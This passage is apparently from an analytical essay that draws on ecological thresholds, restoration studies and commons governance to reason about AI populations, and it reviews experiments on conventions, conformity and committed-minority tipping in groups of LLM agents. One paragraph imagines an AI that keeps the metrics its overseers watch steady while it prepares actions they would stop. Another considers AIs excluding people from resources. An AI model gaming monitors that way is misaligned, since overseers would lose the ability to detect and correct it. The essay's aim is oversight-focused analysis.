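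Lade and colleagues (2021) replied in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces* that pooling many cases can hide the thresholds in each. Suppose 100 lakes all flip abruptly, one at each level of pressure from 1 to 100. The average gets steadily worse as pressure rises, although no single lake changes gradually. Hillebrand's own simulations support this reply, because random variation soon hid thresholds the team had built into the data.

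Some places also show direct evidence of thresholds. Rocha and colleagues cite coastal waters, where many fish die once dissolved oxygen falls below 2 millilitres per litre. The 2021 *Special feature* on resilience in long-term ecological datasets describes several past reorganisations, while the experiments in Hillebrand's data rarely lasted longer than some tens of generations. Hillebrand and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their records were too short, and replied that nobody could refute a theory of thresholds if its defenders could always ask for longer ones.

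Shallow lakes are the textbook example of two stable states, which makes the findings of *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) harder to dismiss. The paper compared nutrients and algae in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. In any one year, lakes with the same nutrient levels can have very different amounts of algae, which might mean that some are in a clear state and others in a murky one. If so, the two groups should stay apart when researchers average several years of data, whereas if the differences are only year-to-year variation, averaging should bring the lakes closer to a single line relating algae to nutrients.

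In the 99 lakes with enough data, nutrients explained 71 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 84 per cent in five-year averages. Simulated lakes with two stable states showed no such improvement. Davidson and colleagues also report that where managers removed fish without reducing nutrients, the water typically turned murky again over five to ten years. In the lake equation, one push can clear a murky lake permanently, but many real lakes seem to have stayed clear for only a few years after a push.

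This test is also limited because it measured algae but not plants, and because simulated lakes with occasional, unstable second states looked much like lakes with only one state. O'Brien and colleagues did find a few shifts consistent with two stable states. *Foundation species stabilize an alternative eutrophic state in nutrient-disturbed ponds* (2024) found in an experiment that key species can keep a pond in a different state after nutrients disturb it. Most ecosystems under growing pressure probably get worse gradually, while a minority flip to another state.

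A gradual decline can do as much harm as a sudden one, and people waiting for a sudden collapse may overlook it. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be such a decline. Still, not knowing where a threshold lies is a poor reason to ignore it. Lade and colleagues cite experiments in which people sharing a resource avoided a threshold once they knew it existed.

### What the systems that flipped had in common

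In most of the cases that flipped, the new state helped to maintain itself. Mud kept out the light that plants needed, for example, and algae took the space that corals needed. In the Aleutians, and in Jamaica after the loss of the fish, a single species did an essential job that no other species could do. Often something also hid the damage, as when the cod's dense shoals kept catches high and Jamaica's urchins did the work of the missing fish. Lake Victoria and Guam each had an introduced species that nothing there could control.

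Where change was smooth, outside pressure seems to have set the system's state directly, and feedbacks were too weak or short-lived to override it. In the lakes Davidson studied, more nutrients meant more algae. Variety across space probably also helps keep change smooth. If different patches reach their thresholds at different times, the whole system changes gradually, and healthy patches can resupply damaged ones. Hastings and colleagues say that strong links between patches can undo this protection, because once populations in different places rise and fall together, one bad year can wipe out all of them.

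These patterns come from a few dramatic cases, but they suggest what to look for among AIs. An AI whose success brings it resources for further success has the kind of feedback that made lakes and reefs flip. A population of AIs is more like the ecosystems that changed smoothly if unrelated systems share each essential job and a failure in one country or industry doesn't coincide with failures elsewhere.

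### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI systems can change much faster than species. The Nile perch took two decades to overrun Lake Victoria, whereas a developer can send a new model to millions of users in a day. This makes it more likely that conditions will change faster than anyone can adapt. Some changes are also easier to reverse than the extinction of a cichlid species, because a developer can restore last month's model from a saved copy.

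The cod misled scientists by accident when they gathered in shoals. An AI that knew which measurements its overseers relied on could deliberately keep those measurements steady while it prepared to do something they would have stopped. Warning signs that worked in Peter Lake could fail against such a system even with perfect monitoring.

AIs can also make agreements. Those facing an aggressor might organise a defence and ask for outside help, which the birds on Guam could not do against the snake. The absence of such coalitions in nature is therefore weak evidence that rivals would not restrain a dominant AI.

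People supply the chips and electricity that AI systems run on, so for now they can cut off a dangerous system, which nobody could do with the snake. But in the ecological cases, people were the hunters, farmers and managers, and however badly they suffered from a collapse, they were not among the species that disappeared. In a world of powerful AIs, they could be at risk of disappearing, as the cichlids were.

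## Ecosystems left alone compared with ecosystems that were managed

The recovery of a lake or a kelp forest is weak evidence about whether help was necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Ecologists test this more directly by comparing damaged places that people worked to restore with damaged places that people left alone once the damage had stopped.

### Ending the damage and doing more

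*Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) combined 400 studies of recovery from logging, farming, mining, oil spills, nutrient pollution and altered water flows. The studies contained 5,142 measures of recovery. The paper called recovery passive if people had only ended the disturbance, and active if they had also done something to speed recovery, such as planting trees.

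The median measure started at 10 per cent of its undamaged value, and the median rate of improvement was 2.9 per cent a year. Every type of ecosystem improved, but few recovered completely, and improvement slowed over time. Active restoration did not make recovery faster or more complete.

Most of the studies covered only one of the two approaches, so the comparison is largely between restored sites in one place and unrestored sites in another. Only 16 studies, with 436 measures, compared the two directly, and they showed no significant difference either. Managers may choose to work on the sites that are recovering worst, which would hide the benefit of their work, but 16 studies were too few to test this. The restored sites had suffered less damage to begin with, which should have favoured them, but they had also had less time to recover.

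When there are few studies, a large difference may not be statistically significant. *The road to recovery*, a review of restoration in tropical and subtropical Asian forests, compared planted plots with plots that were regrowing naturally. The planted plots had about 38 per cent more tree species on average, but with only six studies, the margin of error ran from 8 per cent fewer species to twice as many.

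People had exerted some control over the "passive" sites too, by closing the mine, stopping the logging or cleaning up the river's water supply. Jones and colleagues point out that ending a disturbance can take a lot of work, as removing a dam does. Their result suggests that removing a pressure often achieves as much as removing it and then repairing the damage, but it doesn't support leaving the pressure in place. The equivalent for AI would be to change whatever rewards harmful behaviour, then see how much correction is still needed.

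### Tropical forests and the choice of sites

Leaving nature alone looked even better in *Ecological restoration success is higher for natural regeneration than for active restoration* (Crouzeilles, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017). The paper used 133 studies of tropical forests, with 1,728 comparisons between recovering forest and old or little-disturbed forest. Natural regrowth did 34 to 56 per cent better than active restoration on measures of plants, birds and invertebrates, and 19 to 56 per cent better on measures of forest structure, such as tree height and density. Planting and soil preparation can also cost between $1,400 and $34,000 a hectare.

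To make the comparison fair, the researchers repeatedly drew one random sample of regrowing sites and one of restored sites. They kept a pair only if the two samples were similar in rainfall, surrounding forest, past land use and time since recovery began. Without this matching, the regrowing and restored forests appeared similar in structure.

Regrowth still fell short of old forest by 7 to 17 per cent in biodiversity and 7 to 32 per cent in structure. About three-quarters of the biodiversity data were counts of individuals or species, which recover much sooner than the original mix of species. *Rewilding plants and vegetation* cites a review in which that mix took more than 120 years to return.

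Reid, Fagan and Zahawi (2018), in *Positive site selection bias in meta-analyses comparing natural regeneration to active forest restoration*, objected that the sites were not comparable. Researchers generally study natural regrowth where a young forest already stands, but they study planting in many kinds of places, including some where forest might never have returned without it. According to UMBC (2018), the university where Fagan works, the planted sites ranged from abandoned coal mines to fields where cattle had compacted the soil.

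An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose farmers abandon 100 pastures. Half have loose soil and tree seeds nearby, so forest grows back on its own, and the other half stay mostly grass. The table shows the number of tree species after 30 years, as a percentage of the number in old forest.

| | 50 pastures where forest returns | 50 pastures that stay grass | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
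| Left alone | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Planted | 85 | 55 | 70 |

Planting helps in both kinds of pasture and raises the overall average from 45 to 70. But researchers who look for "natural regrowth" will find it only in the first 50 pastures, where the average is 80. If they compare that with the average of 70 across all planted sites, planting appears to do harm. Matching the sites for rainfall and age doesn't correct the error if the two kinds of pasture differ in soil but not in rainfall or age.

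Some studies of natural regrowth include only sites where forest has already grown back. *Large-Scale Forest Restoration Accompanied by Biodiversity Recovery* describes 50 natural-regrowth sites in Costa Rica, all of which were already forest when their owners applied for conservation payments, so pastures where regrowth had failed could not have entered the sample.

Crouzeilles, Lindenmayer and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on "Positive site selection bias in meta-analyses"*, accepted that this bias might exist. They expected a similar bias in favour of planted sites, which would arise if researchers seldom studied failed plantings. They denied that either bias invalidated a properly controlled analysis. But the two biases cancel only if they are about equally strong, and the researchers' matching could not correct for differences they had not measured. The reported advantage of 34 to 56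 per cent is therefore weak evidence that leaving a given pasture alone would work better than planting it.

Experiments avoid the problem by assigning treatments at random. *Restoration interventions mediate tropical tree recruitment dynamics over time* (Kulikowski, Zahawi and colleagues, 2023) followed 13 former farm sites in Costa Rica for about a decade. Each site had three plots measuring 50 by 50 metres. The team planted 313 trees evenly across one plot, 86 trees in six clusters in another, and none in the third.

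Among the trees that arrived by themselves, seedlings of fast-growing pioneer species were 14 per cent more likely to survive in the plots with clusters than in the unplanted ones. Pioneer saplings at first grew fastest in the unplanted plots, which had more light, but this advantage faded. In all the unplanted plots together, the team found only 42 young trees of the species that arrive later in a forest's development, too few to analyse. The clusters did at least as well as the full plantations, with about a quarter as many planted trees. The team also gave the unplanted plots some help by cutting back the vegetation in every plot for the first two and a half years.

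### Where ending the damage was not enough

Whether an ecosystem needs help to recover depends partly on what the damage removed. *A global review of past land use, climate, and active vs. passive restoration* (Meli, Holl and colleagues, 2017) examined 166 studies of forests. Logged forests generally recovered quickly, mostly without further help. Planting trees on old farmland did not consistently improve recovery. At former mines, managers nearly always reshaped the ground or improved the soil as well as planting trees, and recovery was rapid. Since hardly anyone left a mine alone, these sites can't show how much of the recovery was due to the work.

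Earlier studies had found that trees in the grasslands of Kibale, Uganda, failed to establish themselves without help. *Chronosequence Resampling Elucidates Tree Community and Forest Structure Recovery Patterns* reports gradual, partial recovery after planting there. On dry farmland and grazing land, *A meta-analysis contrasting active versus passive restoration practices in dryland agricultural ecosystems* found consistent benefits from active restoration across 42 studies, with the largest benefits from adding water.

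The brown tree snake ate the birds in Guam's forests, leaving no animals to spread the trees' seeds. *The need for carbon finance schemes to tackle overexploitation of tropical forest wildlife* cites a finding that regrowing forest there has half as many tree species as it does on neighbouring islands that still have their animals. Protecting the land from loggers would not bring back the missing species.

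Lakes and rivers were further from full recovery than any other ecosystem in Jones and colleagues' data. One reason may be that the damage was still going on, since nutrients reach a lake from many scattered sources. Other lakes may stay damaged because of hysteresis, even after the inflow of nutrients has fallen.

In most of these places, recovery needed soil, water, seeds or animals that the site could no longer supply. A hospital that switches off a faulty AI system could be in the same position. Switching it off may be enough if the staff still know how to do the work, but otherwise someone will have to retrain them.

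Fagan advises waiting a year or two to see whether a forest regrows naturally, since natural regrowth costs nothing, and intervening if it doesn't. Jones and colleagues also recommend trying passive recovery first. Waiting is a reasonable way to find out whether an abandoned pasture will recover, because little gets worse in the meantime, but it would be a poor way to deal with an AI that was gathering more power each month.

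### How control can make a system fragile

Before the twentieth century, light fires regularly burned through many of the dry pine forests of the western United States. They cleared dead wood and killed seedlings but spared most of the large trees. In 1935 the US Forest Service set a goal of controlling every fire by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported. For decades its crews put out nearly all fires while they were still small.

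The forests grew denser as a result. According to a research summary from FRAMES, an American fire science exchange, white fir, which tolerates fire poorly, filled the space beneath older trees. White fir is also more likely to die when spruce budworm attacks, and the dead trees can make the next fire more intense.

A simple calculation shows that successful control can make the eventual failure worse. Suppose dead wood builds up by one unit a year, a fire starts every ten years, and large trees survive any fire that burns less than 30 units. Without firefighters, each fire burns 10 units and the large trees live. If crews put out nine fires in ten, a fire escapes them about once a century, and it then has about 100 units to burn. Fires are now ten times rarer, but a typical one kills the large trees. Real dead wood rots, so it doesn't build up indefinitely, but the fires that escape are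 mostly those that burn in hot, dry, windy weather, when they do the most damage.

Withdrawing the crews would not restore the old pattern at once, because the first fires would reach a forest full of fuel. Managers therefore often thin the trees and set small fires before they let natural fires burn. A system that has depended on control for decades may collapse when the control stops, even if it would have been stable had nobody ever controlled it.

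Holling and Meffe (1996) argued in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* that managed ecosystems follow a general pattern. Control works at first, but it reduces the system's natural variation. As variation falls, the system becomes less resilient and more vulnerable to outside shocks. Their "Golden Rule" was that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

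Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, combined their argument with two related ones and set out the result step by step. He added that control can also do harm when a distant authority applies the same rules everywhere, including where they don't suit local conditions. When problems follow, the authority often responds with more of the same control, which treats the symptoms but not the cause. Cox also warned against condemning everything these arguments associate with central control, since some of it may be unavoidable or even desirable. The arguments explain how control can fail, but they rest on selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

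Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, used computer models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle range to test what happens when a manager tries to reduce variation from year to year. Yearly variation fell, but swings over longer periods grew, and each system collapsed at levels of pollution, fishing or grazing that it could otherwise have withstood.

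Slow swings are more dangerous than quick ones because their effects add up. Suppose a system keeps 80 per cent of its displacement from one year to the next, and four yearly shocks of size 1 hit it. If the shocks alternate (+1, −1, +1, −1), the displacement is 1, then −0.2, 0.84 and −0.33. If they come as +1, +1, −1, −1, it reaches 1.8 in the second year. Only the second series would cross a threshold at 1.5. A manager who makes each year more like the one before replaces quick alternations with long runs in the same direction.

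For simple linear systems, engineers have a law for this trade-off. The sum of the logarithm of the variance over all frequencies, from the fastest swings to the slowest, stays the same whatever the controller does. Suppose the variance starts evenly spread across frequencies. A controller that halves it over the faster half must then double it, on average, over the slower half, which raises the overall variance by a quarter.

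No equally complete theory covers systems with thresholds, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge using a small family of models. When the manager in the fishery model steadied the catch, the average catch also rose slightly, so overfishing explains part of the collapse. The models show that holding variation down can bring a collapse closer, but a manager can't use them to work out how much variation a real lake or fishery needs.

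Reducing variation also removes information. The warning signs in Peter Lake were larger and longer-lasting fluctuations, and a manager who had smoothed them out would have seen nothing unusual. Similarly, an operator who quietly corrected every small failure in a group of AI agents would learn little about how the group copes by itself, and might miss signs that it was coping less well. Carpenter and colleagues recommend tolerating only variation that the system can survive. Their results support letting AI traders sometimes lose money, but not tolerating failures as severe as an engineered plague.

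Limiting a pressure on an ecosystem is different from suppressing its variation. A cap on fertiliser reduces the nutrients flowing into a lake but still lets the lake change with the weather. The evidence of harm is about managers trying to hold the lake itself steady.

### Rules that the users make themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a third possibility, in which the people who use a pasture, fishery or irrigation system make and enforce their own rules. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin had argued that shared pastures end in ruin, because each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow while everyone shares the damage. According to Cox, many scholars hold that this prediction applies only where no property arrangements exist. Ostrom and her colleagues complained that officials used the prediction to justify central control, as if users could never change their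 situation.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described farmers in the Swiss village of Törbel who had shared their alpine pastures for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows up the mountain in summer than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders.

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best places to fish. After a decade of trial and error, they listed all the good places and drew lots for them each September. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. A fisher who found someone else at a good spot on his day was sure to object, so the system needed hardly any separate policing.

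The arrangements that lasted shared several conditions. Everyone knew who had the right to use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who lived under them could help to change them. The monitors were users or answered to the users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. Governments let the users organise. In larger systems, small groups handled local matters and belonged to larger groups. In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found these conditions well supported.

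The fine for a first offense was often much smaller than the profit from breaking the rule. Ostrom argued that most users would keep the rules as long as they could see that most others did, and monitoring gave them that assurance. A small fine reminded an occasional offender that others were watching, without driving him out of the group.

The arrangements failed where several conditions were missing. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, net owners took turns at the best times and places, but they could not stop the number of nets from growing, partly because politicians blocked enforcement of a legal limit. At Bodrum, in Turkey, small boats, trawlers, sport fishers and charter boats competed for the same fish and had no effective way to agree on limits. Ostrom judged even Alanya's arrangement to be fragile, because its fishers had no firm limit on how many people could join them.

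Ostrom looked for arrangements that had lasted a long time, so her successful cases can't show how often groups manage to govern themselves. Comparing them with failures can still help identify the conditions that matter. In the successful groups, the users controlled both the standing rules and the active steering. They needed no outside controller, but their arrangements did not balance themselves as a forest might.

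AI systems might meet some of these conditions easily. They could keep complete records of each other's actions, and in experiments AI agents have already written rules for a simulated fishery. Membership would be harder to control, because an expelled AI could return as a copy under another name. Small penalties for a first offence make sense only if the group can survive that offence.

Even a successful arrangement of this kind protects its own members first. In 1483 the people of Törbel agreed that an outsider who bought land in the village would gain no right to the shared pastures. AIs could govern their resources as carefully and for as long, and still exclude people from using them.

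## Experiments on how groups of AI agents reach and leave agreement

Groups of AI agents can settle on a simple convention within a few rounds of a game, with nobody in charge, whereas the fishers at Alanya took about ten years to agree on who would fish where. Most experiments on this build each group from copies of one large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots.

### Agreement without a coordinator

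In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. At each turn, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters each. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five turns, but its instructions did not mention a group, so it had no reason to seek agreement with anyone except its current partner. Whole groups still settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 also agreed.

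A version with only two letters shows how this happens. With one of the models, agents kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time when their first choice matched their partner's, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time when it didn't. A letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, so more agents keep it and its lead grows. Once everyone uses the same letter, the group stays with it.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may know the naming game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argued that agents can converge only by adapting to the names the others use, which a memorised answer wouldn't help them do. For predicting what AI agents will do, where this behaviour comes from matters less than whether it carries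 over to situations unlike any well-known game, and naming-game experiments can't show that.

Agents can also agree quickly because they already share a habit. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six models reached a convention at the earliest moment the test could detect one. The researchers had kept full records for five of them, and in those records every one of the first 20 turns was a match on the first name in the list. Those agents didn't need to influence each other to agree. This can't explain Ashery and colleagues' result, because they shuffled the list for every agent at every turn.

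*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (*Science Advances*, August 2026), studies groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of what all the others supported and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward and no instruction to agree. In the 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running the weaker Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

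Let m be the share of agents supporting option A minus the share supporting option B, so that m is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose A was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either option. At β = 2, it chooses A 69 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the group supports A, and 92 per cent of the time if 80 per cent does. At this setting, a small lead grows because agents choose the majority option more often than its current share of support.

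Larger groups need a stronger pull to reach unanimity. Even when everyone supports A, an agent that chooses again picks B with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or about e^(−2β). At β = 2 this is 1.8 per cent, which means about one dissenter per round in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. A group of N agents can become unanimous fairly quickly only if it produces fewer than about one dissenter per round, which requires

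β > ½ ln N.

The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Because β fell as groups grew, each model had a group size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The preprint's timing data for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run at 1,000 agents, so that figure is less certain than those for smaller groups.

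Unanimity is also a strict test. A group of any size with β = 2 would settle with about 98 per cent of its agents on one side, which for most purposes is agreement, so a group that is "too large to coordinate" may still be very one-sided.

### How a group gets stuck against its own leaning

The agents in that study had no reason to prefer either option. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents real topics, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels, on which models do have leanings. The formula then needs one more term:

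P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The new term, h, is the agent's own leaning, which is positive if the agent favours A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 60 per cent of the time.

To find where such a group settles, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then 2P − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group is in equilibrium when this equals the current value of m:

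m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose that the agents lean towards A but most of them currently support B, so that m = −u for some positive u. Rearranging the equation gives

h = u − artanh(u)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The right-hand side is the leaning that a majority of size u would exactly hold in check. For β above 1, it starts at zero when u is zero, rises to a peak, and then falls as u approaches 1. If h is above the peak, no majority for B can hold, and the group always returns to A. If h is below it, the group can get stuck at B.

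The peak is where the slope of the right-hand side is zero, which happens at u = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest leaning that a majority can override:

h limit = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2, u is 0.707 and artanh(u) is 0.881, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The table shows how the limit changes with β.

| Pull of the majority, β | Limit on h | Group with h = 0.1 | Group with h = 0.4 |
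|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | always recovers | always recovers |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | can get stuck | always recovers |
| 2 | 0.27 | can get stuck | always recovers |
| 3 | 0.43 | can get stuck | can get stuck |
| 4 | 0.54 | can get stuck | can get stuck |

With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equation has three solutions: m = 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. In a group of 50, these correspond to about 49 agents supporting A, 30 supporting B, and 48 supporting B. The middle solution is the tipping point between the other two. If well under 30 agents initially support B, the group moves to A, the option its members prefer. If well over 30 do, the group moves to B and stays there, because each agent that reconsiders chooses A only 3.5 per cent of the time.

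With h = 0.4, the group moves away from B even if every agent starts out supporting it. If all the agents chose again at the same time in each round, m would go from −1 to about −0.83, −0.70, −0.54, −0.27, 0.26 and then 0.87. The agents who switch in each round make it easier for others to switch in the next.

As in the lake, two stable states are possible only if the feedback is strong enough, which here means β > 1. The state against the group's leaning is metastable, since the group would not settle there from an even split. A chance run of dissenting choices will eventually free a group stuck in that state, but the average wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. In the example with h = 0.1, doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents makes the wait more than 2,000 times longer.

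A stuck group does not need permanent steering. Anyone who reduced support for B to well below 30 agents could then stop intervening, and the group would finish moving to A by itself. One push could likewise clear the murky lake at a = 0.50.

### What the groups did

De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60 per cent of the pairs were in the region where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini, the ChatGPT model they used. These are shares of topics on which a group could get stuck, not the chance that it will, because a group also needs a starting majority on the wrong side or something that creates one.

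The researchers then tested the prediction directly. For each model, they chose 20 pairs at random and started groups with about 95 per cent of agents on the side the model leaned against. Groups tended to stay on that side when h was below the limit, but moved to the side the model favoured when h was above it.

One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, groups of Gemma agents always moved towards self-identification. When 70 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups moved towards it and others moved away. When 90 per cent did, nearly all groups stayed with it. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups always returned to renewable energy, whatever the starting majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B recovered on the gender pair too, so the danger of a group getting stuck with its starting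 majority depends on both the model and the topic.

To test for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their position to a group of 50 ordinary agents. They went in small steps from 30 fixed agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back again. On the gender pair, the ordinary group switched sides at different points in each direction, so with the same number of fixed agents it could hold either position, depending on what had come before. The ordinary agents had no memory, so the past could affect them only through the group's current majority.

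On the gender pair, a group tipped by 35 fixed agents stayed tipped after the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, however, a group returned to its earlier position even after the researchers had added and removed 225 fixed agents. In some other cases, a share of fixed agents below 10 per cent was enough to tip a group. The equation predicted the tipping points fairly well across models and topics.

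The paper uses "misaligned" only to mean that a stuck group holds a position its members lean against. The pairs of positions include cats and dogs, and many are ordinary political disagreements. The same mechanism could keep agents that lean towards a harmful position in a harmless one. The results do establish that safe behaviour in a test of one agent doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in a group.

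More capable models may be more prone to this. In three model families, the larger model generally had the higher β, but the difference was pronounced in only one. As groups grew to as many as 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly, and the agents' own leanings weakened. In the *Science Advances* experiment, by contrast, β fell as groups grew. The newer experiment used later models and different instructions, and nobody has worked out which explains the difference.

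The numbers also depend on the set-up. Rewording the instructions preserved the S-shaped curve but could move a topic across the limit. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum, in models that had it. An agent that thinks about why it holds a position might resist a majority better, or might find reasons to join it.

### Groups that go where their members don't lean

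In the conformity model, a group that starts evenly split moves towards the option its members individually lean towards. Groups with memory are less predictable. In the two-letter naming game, Ashery and colleagues found that agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often, yet their groups favoured one of the letters. The models responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Such differences add up over many turns, and testing agents without a history would not reveal them.

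Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models in a matching game with 11 pairs of words. To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities. Some groups exaggerated their members' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference that single agents lacked. In one reversal, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The words were only labels in the game, so this result isn't evidence of how the agents would treat anyone.

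The outcome was more certain in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" was 60 per cent in groups of three, 72 per cent in groups of ten, 98 per cent in groups of 100 and practically 100 per cent in groups of 1,000. A few lucky matches can decide the result in a small group, but luck averages out as the group grows, so a large group settles on whichever word has the advantage. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

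Predictability helps anyone overseeing a large population of agents, provided they test groups of the right size. A test with ten agents could miss an outcome that is certain with a thousand.

A few groups never settled on one word. Large groups of Llama agents kept using both words when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues found that both unanimous states were unstable in May's sense, because small departures from them grew. Even a game that rewards agreement can therefore have no stable state in which everyone agrees.

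### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority, a group of agents that never change their choice, can overturn a convention that formed by itself. In experiments with people, a minority of about 25 per cent was enough. Ashery and colleagues found that the minority needed among AI agents ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which of two letters the group had adopted. In one case, a group abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

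Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured how large a minority must be to replace one convention with another. They tested both directions for every pair among eight words for emotions, and did the same with other sets of words. They used four fairly small open models and modelled very large groups with equations, which they checked against simulations. In groups of DeepSeek agents, a minority of 3 per cent could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. The thresholds for another pair were closer, at 21 and 29 per cent. Some changes happened spontaneously, and some were impossible with a minority of any size.

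So a convention's resilience depends on the disturbance, and we have to specify which one, as Carpenter and colleagues argued about ecosystems. A group of AI agents that resisted one alternative in every test might give way easily to another.

A group can also reach a new convention through an intermediate one. Flint and colleagues found cases where each of the two steps needed a smaller minority than the direct change, and cases where the two steps were possible but the direct change was not. Such routes were uncommon. Fewer than 10 per cent of routes with one intermediate step needed a smaller minority than the direct change when both steps were added together. They were also rarer than they would have been if the same thresholds had been assigned to the pairs of conventions at random. A convention that is hard to overturn directly is therefore usually hard to overturn indirectly too, but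 an overseer would have to check the alternatives to be sure.

The same findings apply to overseers who want to move agents away from a bad convention. Making a third option available could raise or lower the threshold, even if nobody promoted it. When the committed agents withdrew before the change was complete, in 3 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the group ended up with a third convention that nobody had promoted. A regulator who gave a population of AIs one short push could therefore leave it in a state that neither side had intended.

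### Mixed groups, networks and harder tasks

In nearly all of these experiments, every agent was a copy of the same model and could meet every other agent. The words were arbitrary, and nothing depended on the outcome. Researchers have begun to relax these conditions one at a time.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from the same family, including recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each group had eight agents of each size, and each size started with its own meaningless label. The groups still tended to converge, and in all seven families the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with only two sizes, the stronger model's label won 67 to 83 per cent of the time. When the groups instead mixed three models of similar size from different families, the three labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, close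 to an even split.

The researchers attribute this to the stronger model repeating the majority view in its own memory more consistently, which gives it more influence over the others. So variety among AIs doesn't prevent agreement, but the strongest AI is likely to determine what they agree on. This could matter a great deal if the convention were about how to divide resources or whom to trust, rather than a meaningless label, although agents with something to lose might not give way so easily.

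Mixing models from different developers may also add less variety than it seems to. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in similar directions across the 100 topics, and models from the same family were the most alike.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded choices of four older models to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When each agent could meet only a few others, agreement took up to 12 times as long. The same word usually won. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, only two had a different winner on some networks. Sparse networks also produced agreement in one of the two Llama cases that had never settled.

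But for most models, agents on a network were easier to tip than agents who could all meet each other. On the most uneven network, the median threshold was 35 per cent when the committed agents had the fewest connections, 16 per cent when they were placed at random, and 3 per cent when they had the most connections. Many real systems have a few agents that deal with many others, so thresholds from fully mixed groups probably overstate how resilient those systems are. The result is consistent with Baron's finding that uneven connections make a random system less stable. It also gives overseers a reason to watch the most connected agents most closely.

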